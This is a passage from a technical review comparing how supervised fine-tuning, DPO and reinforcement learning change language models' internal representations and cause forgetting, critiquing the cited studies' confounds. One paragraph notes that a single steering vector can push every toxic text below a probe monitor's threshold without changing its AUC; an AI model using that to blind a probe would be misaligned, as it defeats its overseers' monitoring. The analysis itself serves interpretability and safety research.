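The angles are relative to the base model, and the probabilities are those each model assigns to text showing the behaviour. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite behavioural geometry, while "reward optimization" mostly reweights what is already there. All their controlled reward runs used DPO, although some training scripts were labelled "RL", so the experiment provides no direct evidence about policy-gradient methods.

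The comparison between SFT and DPO has a serious confound too. SFT ran for 100 to 600 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, while DPO ran for 60 steps at $5 \times 10^{-7}$. Both used AdamW, whose step size depends mainly on the learning rate. Multiplying learning rate by number of steps suggests that SFT could move the weights 33 to 200 times as far as DPO.

DPO also barely changed the behaviour. The base model's repetition probability was about 0.908, and DPO moved it to 0.918 when training for repetition and to 0.885 when training against it. In generated text, the repetition rate was even lower after training for repetition (0.40) than after training against it (0.43). On sycophancy, the two DPO runs started from about 0.355 and ended at 0.370 and 0.342, while SFT towards sycophancy reached 0.886.

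DPO hardly changed the model's behaviour, so it isn't surprising that the model also kept its geometry. Behavioural change per degree of rotation would be a fairer measure, and SFT scores higher on it. SFT raised the probability of sycophancy by 0.53 with 24.7° of rotation, while DPO raised it by 0.015 with 10.1°. These are single runs and the DPO changes are tiny, so the ratios are rough, but they don't support the idea that DPO needs less rotation for the same change in behaviour.

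Most of the measured 10° rotation is probably noise from fitting the subspace again, rather than an effect of training. After six steps, when the learning rate was still warming up, the two sycophancy runs had the same angle of 9.06° and the same sycophancy probability, although they were training in opposite directions. Over the next 54 steps, the angle grew by only about one degree in one run and by less in the other.

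The repetition runs contain a similar oddity. Their overlaps of 0.96 and 0.92 equal 24/25 and 23/25, and their angles equal 90°/25 and 180°/25, which is what we would get if one or two of 25 axes had turned by a right angle and the others hadn't moved. Training seems unlikely to do this. A more natural explanation is that the classifier selected one or two different neurons, in which case DPO changed the subspace even less than the table suggests.

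DPO had much larger effects when it started from an SFT model. Three of these four runs used the same DPO settings as before, and the fourth used a larger $\beta$. All four moved the subspace another 4 to 9° away from the base geometry. In the run against repetition, the probability fell from 0.920 to 0.596, but the repetition rate in the generated text rose from 0.37 to 0.56. So DPO doesn't always preserve the geometry, even with a very low learning rate, and its effect depends heavily on the starting model.

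There is still good reason to expect the losses to differ somewhat. In the repetition data, both responses in a pair are identical until the loop begins, so DPO's gradient cancels on that part, while SFT trains on every token and therefore also learns the general style of the responses. This could explain why SFT's angles were similar for opposite goals (27.8° and 25.8° for repetition), although the effects on behaviour were quite different. Style learning may also explain why SFT on truthful answers ended with a higher probability for sycophantic text (0.442) than the DPO runs, even though the same model was the less sycophantic one on a separate preference score. A test of whether the form of the loss matters would need to train both models until their behaviour had changed by the same amount and then compare the angles.

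"Rewriting" is a strong word even for the SFT results. Wang and colleagues projected each fine-tuned model's activations onto the base model's subspace and measured how well this separated text with the behaviour from text without it. SFT turned the behaviour's main directions by about 25° on average, but the base model's subspace still gave between 81 and 97% of the separation that the SFT model's own subspace gave.

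The evidence for "reweighting" is even weaker. If DPO reweights an existing mechanism, it should change how far the hidden states extend along the behaviour's directions or how strongly the output responds to them. Wang and colleagues measured both and found that they usually changed only modestly after DPO, as did the geometry. They acknowledge that their results support preserved geometry more directly than a large shift in either quantity. A changed threshold could still explain the small change in behaviour.

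They also compared ten public base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The separation between repetitive and non-repetitive activations increased in four pairs and decreased in six, while the effect of steering on repetition increased in seven. Instruction tuning evidently doesn't erase the repetition mechanism uniformly. But developers often combine SFT with preference training in such models, so we can't tell from this comparison which loss caused which change.

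### Four meanings of "shallow"

Researchers who call DPO shallow may mean that it changes the hidden states along only a few directions, that it acts mainly in late layers, that its effects are easy to reverse, or that it leaves internal features unchanged. A model can have any of these properties without the others.

Changing hidden states along a single direction can destroy a feature. Ablating the toxicity direction removes the information it carried, and adding a fixed vector afterwards can't restore that information, because the states no longer record which texts were toxic. Rotating the whole hidden space changes the direction of almost every feature, but someone who knows the rotation can undo it exactly.

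A change along a few directions doesn't have to happen late in the network. GPT-2's offset moved the residual stream in a fairly consistent direction, but it built up across many layers. Conversely, a change confined to the last layer could affect hundreds of directions if fitting the training data required it.

The best-supported findings about DPO, at least for toxicity, are that its changes can be reversed and that old components survive it. Raina and colleagues have good evidence of a dominant direction, but only for one broad type of training data. The evidence for late layers is mixed because of GPT-2's offset and because Yang and colleagues took their probe from the final layer. None of these findings yet distinguishes DPO from an SFT run with a similar effect on behaviour.

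Which meaning matters depends on the purpose. A team that wants to remove a dangerous ability should worry if the change is easy to reverse. If a team monitors the model with a probe, it would rather the features stayed unchanged, but even then a single steering vector can disable the probe, because adding the same vector to every hidden state shifts all the probe's scores by the same amount. This can put every toxic text below the threshold without changing the AUC.

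## What do imitation and reinforcement learning each change inside the model?

SFT and a policy gradient push in the same direction on the same correct response, so the gradients give little support to the common view that RL elicits what a model can already do while SFT rewrites the model. Four studies from 2026 examined the internals of fine-tuned models. Wherever they compared RL with another method, RL changed less, but the runs differed in much more than the loss.

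### Features that only one model has

Shi and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on 47,000 maths problems, once with SFT and once with GRPO, making one pass through the problems in each run. The SFT models imitated complete written solutions. The GRPO models wrote their own and were rewarded for correct final answers, with no KL penalty. The researchers then used the crosscoders to compare the models' middle layers.

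Most features contributed about equally to the base model and the fine-tuned one. The SFT crosscoders also contained many features that belonged almost entirely to the SFT model (a decoder fraction above 0.8, in some cases close to 1), and some that only the base model used. The RL crosscoders had few features at either extreme. The three-way crosscoder and a repeat with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same contrast.

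On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 40.0% to 69.2% with SFT and to 71.4% with RL, so SFT didn't produce more new features simply by teaching more maths. This comparison is fairer than Wang and colleagues' comparison of SFT and DPO, because their DPO runs barely changed the behaviour.

But the two models trained on different solutions to the same problems. The SFT solutions came from a stronger model, Qwen3-32B-Instruct, and Shi and colleagues kept those with correct final answers. A model that imitates these solutions has to learn the stronger model's phrasing and habits as well as its maths, and the features for those would look exclusive to the SFT model. The learning rate was also 50 times higher for SFT ($5\times10^{-5}$ against $10^{-6}$). Either difference could produce the extra features, even if the form of the loss had no effect.

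Shi and colleagues also claim that the new features stabilize early under SFT but keep reorganizing under RL. They saved five checkpoints per run, fitted a separate crosscoder to each, and listed the 50 features most specific to the fine-tuned model. The lists overlapped heavily from early on under SFT, whereas under RL, lists from consecutive checkpoints had almost nothing in common until near the end of training.

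The RL result may instead reflect noise in fitting the crosscoders. The RL models had hardly any exclusive features, so their top 50 probably scored only slightly above many others, and small differences in fitting could have reshuffled the list. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) retrained SAEs with different random seeds and found that, in GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in another run. The problem nearly vanished in dictionaries that penalize large feature activations, as Shi and colleagues' crosscoders do, so their lists may be more reliable. Fitting two crosscoders to the same checkpoint would show how much of the turnover is noise.

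### Do those features carry the RL model's gains?

Shi and colleagues then searched for the features behind the RL models' improvement outside mathematics. They took five multiple-choice tests and selected the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. They kept the features that were more active in the RL model on all five tests, which left 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

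Setting these features to zero in the RL models made 14 to 46% of the selected answers wrong again. Fixing them at a high value in the base models corrected 12.5 to 55.6%. On LogiQA and PIQA, two tests not used to choose the features, zeroing them made 12 to 25% of the answers wrong, and amplifying them corrected 23 to 33%.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because the selected questions were all ones that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. Any intervention could therefore only raise the base model's score and lower the RL model's. Random guessing would correct 25% of the base model's answers on LogiQA, which has four options per question, and 50% on PIQA, which has two. The actual gains were no better, at 23 to 24% on LogiQA and 28 to 33% on PIQA. Some of the gains on the original five tests do exceed chance, especially the 55.6% for Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ,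 a science test with four options. But Shi and colleagues report no control with randomly chosen features, and without one the results are weak evidence for a general reasoning mechanism.

The features may only help the model express what it already knows. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about chance with five options, and RL on maths problems raised this to 50.5%. Maths problems are unlikely to have taught it common sense. It more likely knew many of the answers already and became better at selecting an option in the form the test required. RL didn't improve the score of Qwen2.5-7B, which began at 77.6%. Shi and colleagues also conclude that the base models had the knowledge but didn't use it.

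### What GRPO amplified first

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO, saved 13 checkpoints over 600 steps and fitted one SAE to the pooled hidden states of all of them. Each feature therefore has the same direction at every checkpoint, which avoids the problem of matching features between dictionaries. A feature's drift is the change in its mean activation between the first checkpoint and the last.

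The largest drift of any feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27 of 28. The absolute values mean little, since individual features drift by as much as 0.81 elsewhere in the paper. A hidden state is a running total, so a late one includes the changes that all the earlier layers made. The increase with depth therefore doesn't show that training changed the late layers most.

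The features that grew most respond to arithmetic operators, LaTeX delimiters, paragraph breaks and the start of a new reasoning step. Those that shrank respond to connecting text and to the people, objects and units in a problem. Du and colleagues conclude that a short run of RL mainly amplifies formatting.

The reward explains much of this. A response received it only if the answer was correct and enclosed in a prescribed wrapper. Before training, the model produced the wrapper 9% of the time, so most of its correct answers received no reward. A policy gradient reinforces the features that distinguish rewarded responses from unrewarded ones, and at first this was mainly the wrapper. With a reward that ignored formatting, the same loss might have amplified different features.

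To test whether the amplified features cause the improvement, Du and colleagues added the features' directions to the original model's hidden states at layer 27. They scored each response on strict accuracy, which requires the correct answer in the wrapper, and lenient accuracy, which requires only the correct answer.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Wrapper present |
|---|---|---|---|
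| Before RL | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Before RL, with steering | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After RL | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

Steering matched RL on all three measures, while random directions didn't produce the same peak. The confidence intervals imply a test of 120 problems, so the strict scores correspond to 6, 23 and 21 correct answers. The table shows the best of four steering strengths, and the strongest one reduced strict accuracy to zero. Even so, the effect on the wrapper is far too large to be chance. The increase in lenient accuracy, from 33 correct answers to 40 with steering and 37 with RL, could be chance. The experiment shows that a few fixed directions are enough to produce the formatting habit, but it provides almost no evidence about reasoning.

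Longer training did improve the answers themselves. Du and colleagues restarted the run after progress stalled and continued for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate. Lenient accuracy ended at 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the untrained model, and the wrapper appeared in 98% of responses. About 86% of the growth in feature activations took place in the first 50 steps, so the model learned the formatting much faster than it learned to reason better.

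They also isolated a small set of features that the RL model needs for arithmetic. Removing them lowered lenient accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than 0.01. But holding the arithmetic features at a high value in the base model raised accuracy by only 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from RL. These features stayed active throughout a solution in the RL model but faded in the base model. So RL changed, at least in part, how the model keeps a computation going, which a fixed steering vector can't reproduce.

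The dictionary left about 52% of the variance in the hidden states unexplained, so features outside it may have changed unnoticed. Even within it, the overlap between the features active before and after training (those active in both, divided by those active in either) fell to 0.716, which is a noticeable change. GRPO and REINFORCE, whose average gradients on a single prompt differ only in scale, had an overlap of 0.28 between the features they amplified most and 0.61 between those they suppressed most. A difference between SFT and RL has to be larger than the difference between these two RL methods before it tells us much about the loss.

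Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern using another method in *Capsule Lens*, a paper with several of the same authors. They enclosed the hidden states for each concept in a cone-shaped region and tracked the regions through training. Under RL on mathematics, a few concepts became more concentrated at particular layers, while most hardly moved. The regions are crude, though. For human-labelled concepts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, only 57% of the hidden states inside a region belonged to its concept, in a test where chance was 50%.

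Neither paper has an SFT run for comparison. If SFT used responses with the same wrapper, it would probably amplify formatting features too.

### Attention heads before and after

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared attention heads instead of features. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information from one token position to another, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct has 576 of them. They altered chemistry questions, for example by swapping one molecule for another, and copied head activations from the altered question into a run on the original. They then searched for a *circuit*, a small set of heads whose copied activations make the model give the altered question's answer.

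The original model's circuit contained 297 heads. After two epochs of training on science questions, the SFT model's circuit retained 59.0% of them and the RL model's 72.5%.

However, a circuit that includes half of all heads will overlap with almost any other circuit of that size. In a second comparison in the same paper, the SFT circuit had about 265 heads and retained 52% of the original circuit, while the RL circuit had 296 and retained 68%. Random sets of heads of these sizes would contain 46% and 51% of the original circuit. Size alone therefore explains about 5 points of the 16-point gap, and the SFT figure is only 6 points above chance. Rojas Nunez and colleagues report no repeat search on the unchanged model, so we don't know how much two searches would disagree even without training.

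A bigger problem is that it's unclear where RL started. The methods section describes RL as a continuation from the SFT model, but the main figure shows both runs starting at 100% retention. If the methods section is right, RL mainly restored parts of the original circuit that SFT had disrupted, rather than preserving the circuit. Retention did rise during RL, from 69.8% after the first epoch to 72.5% after the second. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, DPO after SFT moved the behaviour's subspace further from the base model.

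SFT also learned the new task faster, so Rojas Nunez and colleagues grouped the models by their accuracy on it. SFT and RL had retained similar shares of the circuit at low accuracy, but at the highest accuracy RL had retained 15.8 percentage points more. This suggests that the gap isn't just because SFT learned more. However, the evidence comes from one model, and the circuit is for chemistry questions rather than for the older abilities that training might damage.

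The paper reports that the RL model had the larger output KL from the original model, even though it kept more of the original's circuit. It gives no KL values, so the size of the difference is unknown. The two findings are compatible because a model can change its answers a lot by using the same heads with different strengths.

### Near-perfect CKA and changed behaviour

In *PRISM*, Runwal and colleagues studied a longer pipeline. Before applying RL, they gave their models *mid-training*, a stage of further next-token prediction on about 27 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, code and science. They measured CKA in three of the models, using encyclopedia text, web text and GSM8K problems.

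Mid-training changed the geometry a good deal. On the maths problems, CKA between the base and mid-trained models fell to about 0.63 at the last layer of Granite-3.3 and 0.41 at a late layer of Nemotron-H. RL changed it so little that the lowest CKA for any layer, model and type of text was 0.9993. Yet RL raised the pass rate on 200 MATH500 problems in all three models, by 4 percentage points for Granite-3.3 and by about 21 for Llama-3.1-8B and Nemotron-H.

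Du and colleagues' steering experiment shows one way both results can hold. Steering adds the same vector to every hidden state at a layer. CKA subtracts the mean of each column before comparing the steered and unsteered states, so the added vector disappears and CKA at that layer is exactly 1 on any fixed set of texts. Yet adding the vector raised the share of responses with the wrapper from 9% to 60%.

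CKA can also miss a much more drastic change if one direction dominates the variance. Suppose a fraction $w$ of the variance lies along one direction that training leaves alone. Training replaces everything else with an unrelated signal of the same variance. If that remainder also lies along a single direction, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{w^2}{w^2 + (1-w)^2}$$

and if it is spread over more directions, CKA is even closer to 1. Delisle and Tan measured $w = 0.969$ in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in *PRISM*. This gives a CKA of 0.999, although every feature outside the dominant direction would be gone.

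We can't conclude that RL did anything so extreme. Excluding the first token of each text cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 3%. How far one direction dominates Runwal and colleagues' text-averaged measurements therefore depends on how they handled that token and how long the texts were. Their CKA also detected mid-training easily. RL clearly disturbed the main directions much less than mid-training did, but a high CKA doesn't rule out changes in smaller features.

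The choice of texts also affects what a comparison finds. Runwal and colleagues ran both models on the same fixed inputs, none of which were solutions the models wrote. The features that grew most in Du and colleagues' experiment respond to step breaks and delimiters, which occur mainly in solutions.

*PRISM* shows most clearly that the results of RL depend on the model it starts from. When Runwal and colleagues applied RL directly to base models, most stayed near zero on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. After mid-training, the same kind of RL produced steady gains. The paper doesn't compare SFT with RL under similar conditions, since mid-training on billions of tokens of new text would change a model more than a short RL run under most losses.

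### Can RL create an ability?

The usual measure in this debate is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses pass@k to distinguish two kinds of improvement. In *capability expansion*, the RL model solves a problem that the base model can't solve with any number of samples. In *efficiency improvement*, both models can solve the problem, but the RL model solves it more reliably.

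Taken literally, the first definition rules out expansion. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so with unlimited sampling the base model will eventually write any correct answer. Researchers have to stop at some finite $k$, and their choice can decide whether they find expansion. If the base model solves a problem with probability $p = 0.001$ per sample, its pass@64 is 6% and its pass@1024 is 64%. If RL then raises $p$ to 0.2, this will look like a new ability to someone who drew 64 samples from the base model, but like an improvement in an existing ability to someone who drew 1,024.

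Some of RL's gains come from eliciting abilities the base model already has. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after RL. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, and on average 23.5% of its samples were correct. In another test, putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 0.396 to 0.748, nearly all of the gain from RL, which reached 0.760. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the examples raised accuracy from 0.360 to 0.452, only about a third of the gain from RL, which reached 0.614.

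Runwal and colleagues argue that RL can go further. They tracked programming problems that Granite-3.3 had failed in all 16 attempts before RL, and the pass rate on these rose steadily during training. But 16 failures don't show that the model couldn't solve a problem before RL. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing 16 times in a row. The problems were also in the RL training set, so the result doesn't show that the model could solve new problems of the same kind.

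*Ring-Zero* (2026) provides stronger evidence because it uses many more samples. During RL on a trillion-parameter model without prior SFT, pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. *Ring-Zero* interprets this as discovery followed by sharpening. Learning the answer format may have contributed to the early rise, as it did for Du and colleagues' much smaller model.

GRPO favours elicitation at first, since the reward contributes no gradient on a prompt until at least one sample succeeds. But the model can still get better at a problem it has never solved by practising the same steps on easier problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL builds new composite skills in this way. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, the whole solution succeeds 0.6% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 60% of the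 time. None of the steps is new, but the ability to finish the problem is practically new. This largely explains why both camps find evidence for their view.

How well the base model fits the task probably explains some of the remaining disagreement, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) suggests. That survey reports cases where RL narrowed the set of problems a model could solve, and others where prolonged RL kept expanding that set on difficult coding tasks.

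A model can gain new abilities by combining old features in new ways, but there is some evidence that RL also creates new features. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that RL had taught to call external tools. The crosscoders used for the comparison had a reserved part of the dictionary that could represent only the RL model. Amplifying one feature from this part added 65 percentage points to the share of prompts on which the RL model named a suitable tool.

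This large effect doesn't establish that RL created the feature. The crosscoder's design forces the reserved features to be exclusive. In an ordinary crosscoder of the same size, the features most specific to the RL model didn't form a separate group, and the best result, a gain of 70 points, required amplifying 33 features. The researchers also steered the RL model, not the base model. The strongest features mostly detect the template of a tool call, so what RL added may be a format. When the researchers passed the base model's activations through the crosscoder, the base model named a suitable tool 6.8% of the time, up from zero, but never in the required format.

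### How much of the contrast is due to the loss?

Besides the loss, the four main studies differ in almost everything that could affect a model's internals:

| Study | Comparison | Where RL started | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | SFT and GRPO | Base model, as for SFT | Teacher's solutions and a higher learning rate for SFT |
| Rojas Nunez and colleagues | SFT and RL | SFT model, according to the methods section | RL model had already been through SFT |
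| Runwal and colleagues | Mid-training and RL | Mid-trained model | 27 billion tokens of new text in mid-training |
| Du and colleagues | RL over time | Instruction-tuned model | No SFT run |

Differences in how much the models learned don't seem to explain the contrast. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, SFT and RL produced similar mathematics scores, and in Rojas Nunez and colleagues' experiment, the gap was widest among the models that had learned the new task best. The other differences are harder to rule out. Only Shi and colleagues clearly started both methods from the same model. Training length also matters, since Du and colleagues would have found little besides formatting if they had stopped after 600 steps.

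The source of the text may matter most. In these experiments, SFT trained the model on text it hadn't written, while RL always used the model's own responses. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* keeps the SFT loss but changes the data, and attributes most of its method's success to sampling fresh responses from the current model. SFT on the correct samples has the same expected gradient as REINFORCE, apart from a scale factor for each prompt. If the form of the loss caused SFT's large internal changes, this kind of SFT should also create many exclusive features and disrupt circuits. None of the four studies examined the internals of a model trained this way.

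## Does the loss decide, or the data it is applied to?

SFT usually trains a model on text from other sources and RL on the model's own outputs, so comparing the two methods varies both the loss and the data. Researchers can separate the two influences by running different losses on similar data and similar losses on different data, because a loss only sets how much each response counts, and the responses can come from any source. Most experiments of this kind measure changes in the model's weights or *forgetting*, a decline in abilities the model had before fine-tuning, and they rarely measure internal features.

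### Crossing the loss with the data

RL differs from SFT in two ways that could plausibly affect forgetting. It samples responses from the model in training, and it usually pushes down the incorrect ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested all four combinations:

| Source of responses | Correct responses only | Correct and incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| The model in training | REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0 | GRPO without a KL penalty |
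| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

SimPO is a contrastive preference loss like DPO but without a reference model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on chemistry questions with each method. GPT-4o wrote the correct solutions for the two off-policy methods, and an external model supplied the incorrect ones for SimPO. To measure forgetting, the researchers tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, knowledge, instruction following and programming.

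REINFORCE behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT. At the same accuracy in chemistry, models trained with the two on-policy methods, GRPO and REINFORCE, had forgotten less and had a smaller KL divergence from the original model. So the source of the responses mattered more than whether the loss used incorrect ones.

REINFORCE and GRPO predictably gave similar results, because their average gradients on any one prompt differ only in scale. The off-policy pair is more informative, because SimPO's incorrect responses change the direction of the gradient but still didn't prevent forgetting.

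A difference in learning rate confounded Shi and colleagues' comparison, but it is unlikely to explain Shenfeld and colleagues' result. Shenfeld and colleagues tried overlapping ranges of learning rates ($1\times10^{-5}$ to $9\times10^{-5}$ for SFT, up to $5\times10^{-5}$ for RL) and compared the best trade-offs that each method reached.

The simpler comparison of SFT with GRPO gave the same result on mathematics, tool use and in a robot-control model. SFT caused the most forgetting when the training task was mathematics, where its solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Larger Qwen models, with up to 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off under SFT on the chemistry questions. However, the full four-way comparison covers only one model and one task.

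Shenfeld and colleagues also measured how much the hidden states had changed, using a variant of CKA restricted to texts that are close neighbours in both models. On Wikipedia paragraphs, the similarity to the original model was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT, at similar accuracy on the new task. They didn't report this measurement for SimPO or for REINFORCE on only correct responses, so the comparison has the same confound as the feature and circuit studies.

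### Why the model's own samples lead to nearby solutions

Most tasks can be solved in many ways, and some solutions are closer to what the model already does. Suppose that B and C are both correct in the earlier example, where responses A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the data set contains only C, SFT moves the model towards (0, 0, 1), whose KL from the starting point, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, is ln 10, or 2.30. The closest policy that is always correct drops A and keeps the ratio of B to C at 3 to 1, which gives (0, 0.75, 0.25) and a KL of only 0.92.

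Sampling from the model and keeping the correct responses produces exactly this closest distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove it in one line. Let $p$ be the model, $S$ the set of correct responses and $q$ any distribution over $S$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big) - \log p(S)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the first is zero only if $q$ is the model's own distribution restricted to correct responses. A policy-gradient step with a reward of 0 or 1 is a gradient step towards that distribution. If every round of training fitted that distribution exactly, and the possible policies formed an exponential family, training would converge to the always-correct policy nearest the initial policy.

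Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network doesn't form such a family, and a gradient step only moves part of the way. This matters even in the example, because the policy gradient's push on a logit is proportional to the response's current probability, so B's logit initially rises three times as fast as C's. If we follow the policy gradient in very small steps until 91% of responses are correct, B has a probability of 0.81 and C has 0.10. The KL is then 0.62, compared with a minimum of 0.57 for that success rate and about 1.8 for SFT on C. The policy gradient reaches a nearby solution but not the nearest one, and with further training C's probability would keep falling relative to B's.

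This argument also holds only if more than one response is correct. If only C were correct, SFT and the policy gradient would both end at (0, 0, 1). If the SFT data contained B and C in a three-to-one ratio, SFT would end at the nearest solution.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on a toy problem. They trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones. The network could answer with any digit of the right parity. One SFT data set labelled all even digits 0 and all odd digits 1, and another used two labels for each parity. A third, the "oracle", drew its labels from the network's original probabilities, restricted to correct answers. SFT on the first two made the network forget more about clothing than RL did at the same accuracy, but SFT on the oracle labels made it forget less than RL did. In another test, SFT on the outputs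 of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off between accuracy and forgetting.

### Does distance from the start predict forgetting?

In the toy problem, forgetting followed nearly the same curve for all the methods when plotted against $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ on the new task. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variance in forgetting. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ explained 93%, changes in activations 52 to 55%, and changes in weights 34 to 58%. The fit for the language models was weaker, at 71%.

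The predictor and the theorem take the arguments of the KL divergence in opposite orders. In the predictor's order, any policy that is always correct is infinitely far from a starting model that is sometimes wrong. The measured values are finite because trained networks never give an incorrect answer a probability of exactly zero, but the theorem doesn't directly explain why this order predicts best. Shenfeld and colleagues also don't have a mechanism that explains why changing a model's behavior on the new task damages its performance on old ones.

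In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a looser relationship between the KL and forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), then tested each model on the other tasks and on mathematics and safety. They also measured the KL in the two smallest models, where its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line explains only about 27% of the variance.

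GRPO had both the lowest KL and the least forgetting, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. The link between KL and forgetting failed mainly among the SFT runs. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on knowledge questions, SFT on the model's own initial answers gave a KL of 3.0 and lowered performance on other tasks by 14.0 points. SFT on a larger model's answers gave a KL of 9.2 but lowered performance by only 11.9 points. The estimates came from 100 examples each, and pooling very different tasks probably weakened the correlation, since KL was far larger on the arithmetic puzzles than on the others. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also conclude that output KL alone doesn't fully predict forgetting. A large KL is a useful warning of forgetting, but comparing the KL of two SFT runs doesn't reliably show which one caused more.

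### Forward and reverse KL

There is a well-known argument that SFT should forget *less* than RL. Let $\pi^*$ be the ideal policy, which has learned the new task and kept its old abilities. SFT on samples from $\pi^*$ minimizes the *forward* KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$. RL with a KL penalty minimizes the *reverse* KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, as the derivation of its optimum showed. (These divergences compare the model with a target, whereas the forgetting studies' KL compares it with its starting point.)

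The two orders of KL divergence penalize different mistakes. Forward KL becomes very large if the model almost never gives a response that the ideal policy gives often, so minimizing it pushes the model to cover all of the ideal policy's responses. Reverse KL becomes large if the model often gives a response that the ideal policy avoids, but it rises little if the model leaves out some of the ideal policy's responses. A model trained with reverse KL could therefore settle on the new behaviour and drop the old one with only a small increase in loss.

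To explain why this prediction fails, Chen and colleagues simulated policies as distributions over a number line. The target had a large peak at −3, representing old knowledge, and a smaller one at 3.5, representing the new task. They trained each policy until its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, then measured how much its overlap with the old peak had fallen.

When the policy was a single bell curve that started near the old peak, the well-known argument held, and forward KL lost less of the overlap (0.64) than reverse KL did (0.70). A single curve can reach the new peak only by either stretching or moving away from the old one, and forward KL favours stretching.

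The result reversed when the policy had two peaks, one near the old knowledge and a spare one at 0.5. Reverse KL uses samples from the policy, so it could slide the spare peak towards the new task and leave the old peak largely intact. Forward KL uses samples from the new task, which lay far from both peaks. It stretched the spare peak and then also took probability from the old one, reducing overlap by 0.12. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is more like the two-peaked policy, because it has many separate behaviours and can change one without changing the rest.

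This is plausible, but the simulation changes more than the order of the KL. The forward-KL samples came only from the new task, so that loss gave no reward for keeping the old peak. Reverse KL can preserve the old peak only if its target includes that peak. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) makes the same objection to another comparison, in which the forward-KL target contained only new data and the reverse-KL target also contained old behaviour. Forward KL also used a learning rate 15 times higher than reverse KL, and at the lower rate it failed to learn the new task. When Chen and colleagues moved the new peak further away, reverse KL also began to forget.

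Reverse KL also describes RL in practice only loosely. RL is equivalent to minimizing reverse KL only if it has a KL penalty, yet Chen and colleagues found that GRPO caused roughly as little forgetting without one, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following. The argument about nearby solutions doesn't need a penalty, so it probably explains more of the practical result than the direction of the KL does.

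### How fresh must the samples be?

The main results of Chen and colleagues agree with those of Shenfeld and colleagues. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gain on the trained task and the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points, were:

| Trained task | SFT: gain / drop | REINFORCE: gain / drop | GRPO: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
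| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

GRPO learned more than SFT on two of the three tasks and forgot far less on all three. REINFORCE also forgot little on Countdown, but it learned little there, so that result isn't very informative. The SFT responses came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A negative drop means a slight improvement.

A more useful comparison keeps the SFT loss and changes only the responses. In *Self-SFT*, the original model wrote five answers per prompt and was then trained for two epochs on the correct ones. This still caused severe forgetting. Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points after training on MMLU, more than the 28.9 it lost with the larger model's answers. Using responses that the model itself wrote before training is therefore not enough to prevent severe forgetting.

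In *Iterative-SFT*, the model wrote new answers at the start of every epoch. In tests on two Qwen models and two tasks, this method matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. SFT on responses saved from a GRPO run also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. Developers may therefore get most of the benefit without sampling at every step, which takes a lot of compute.

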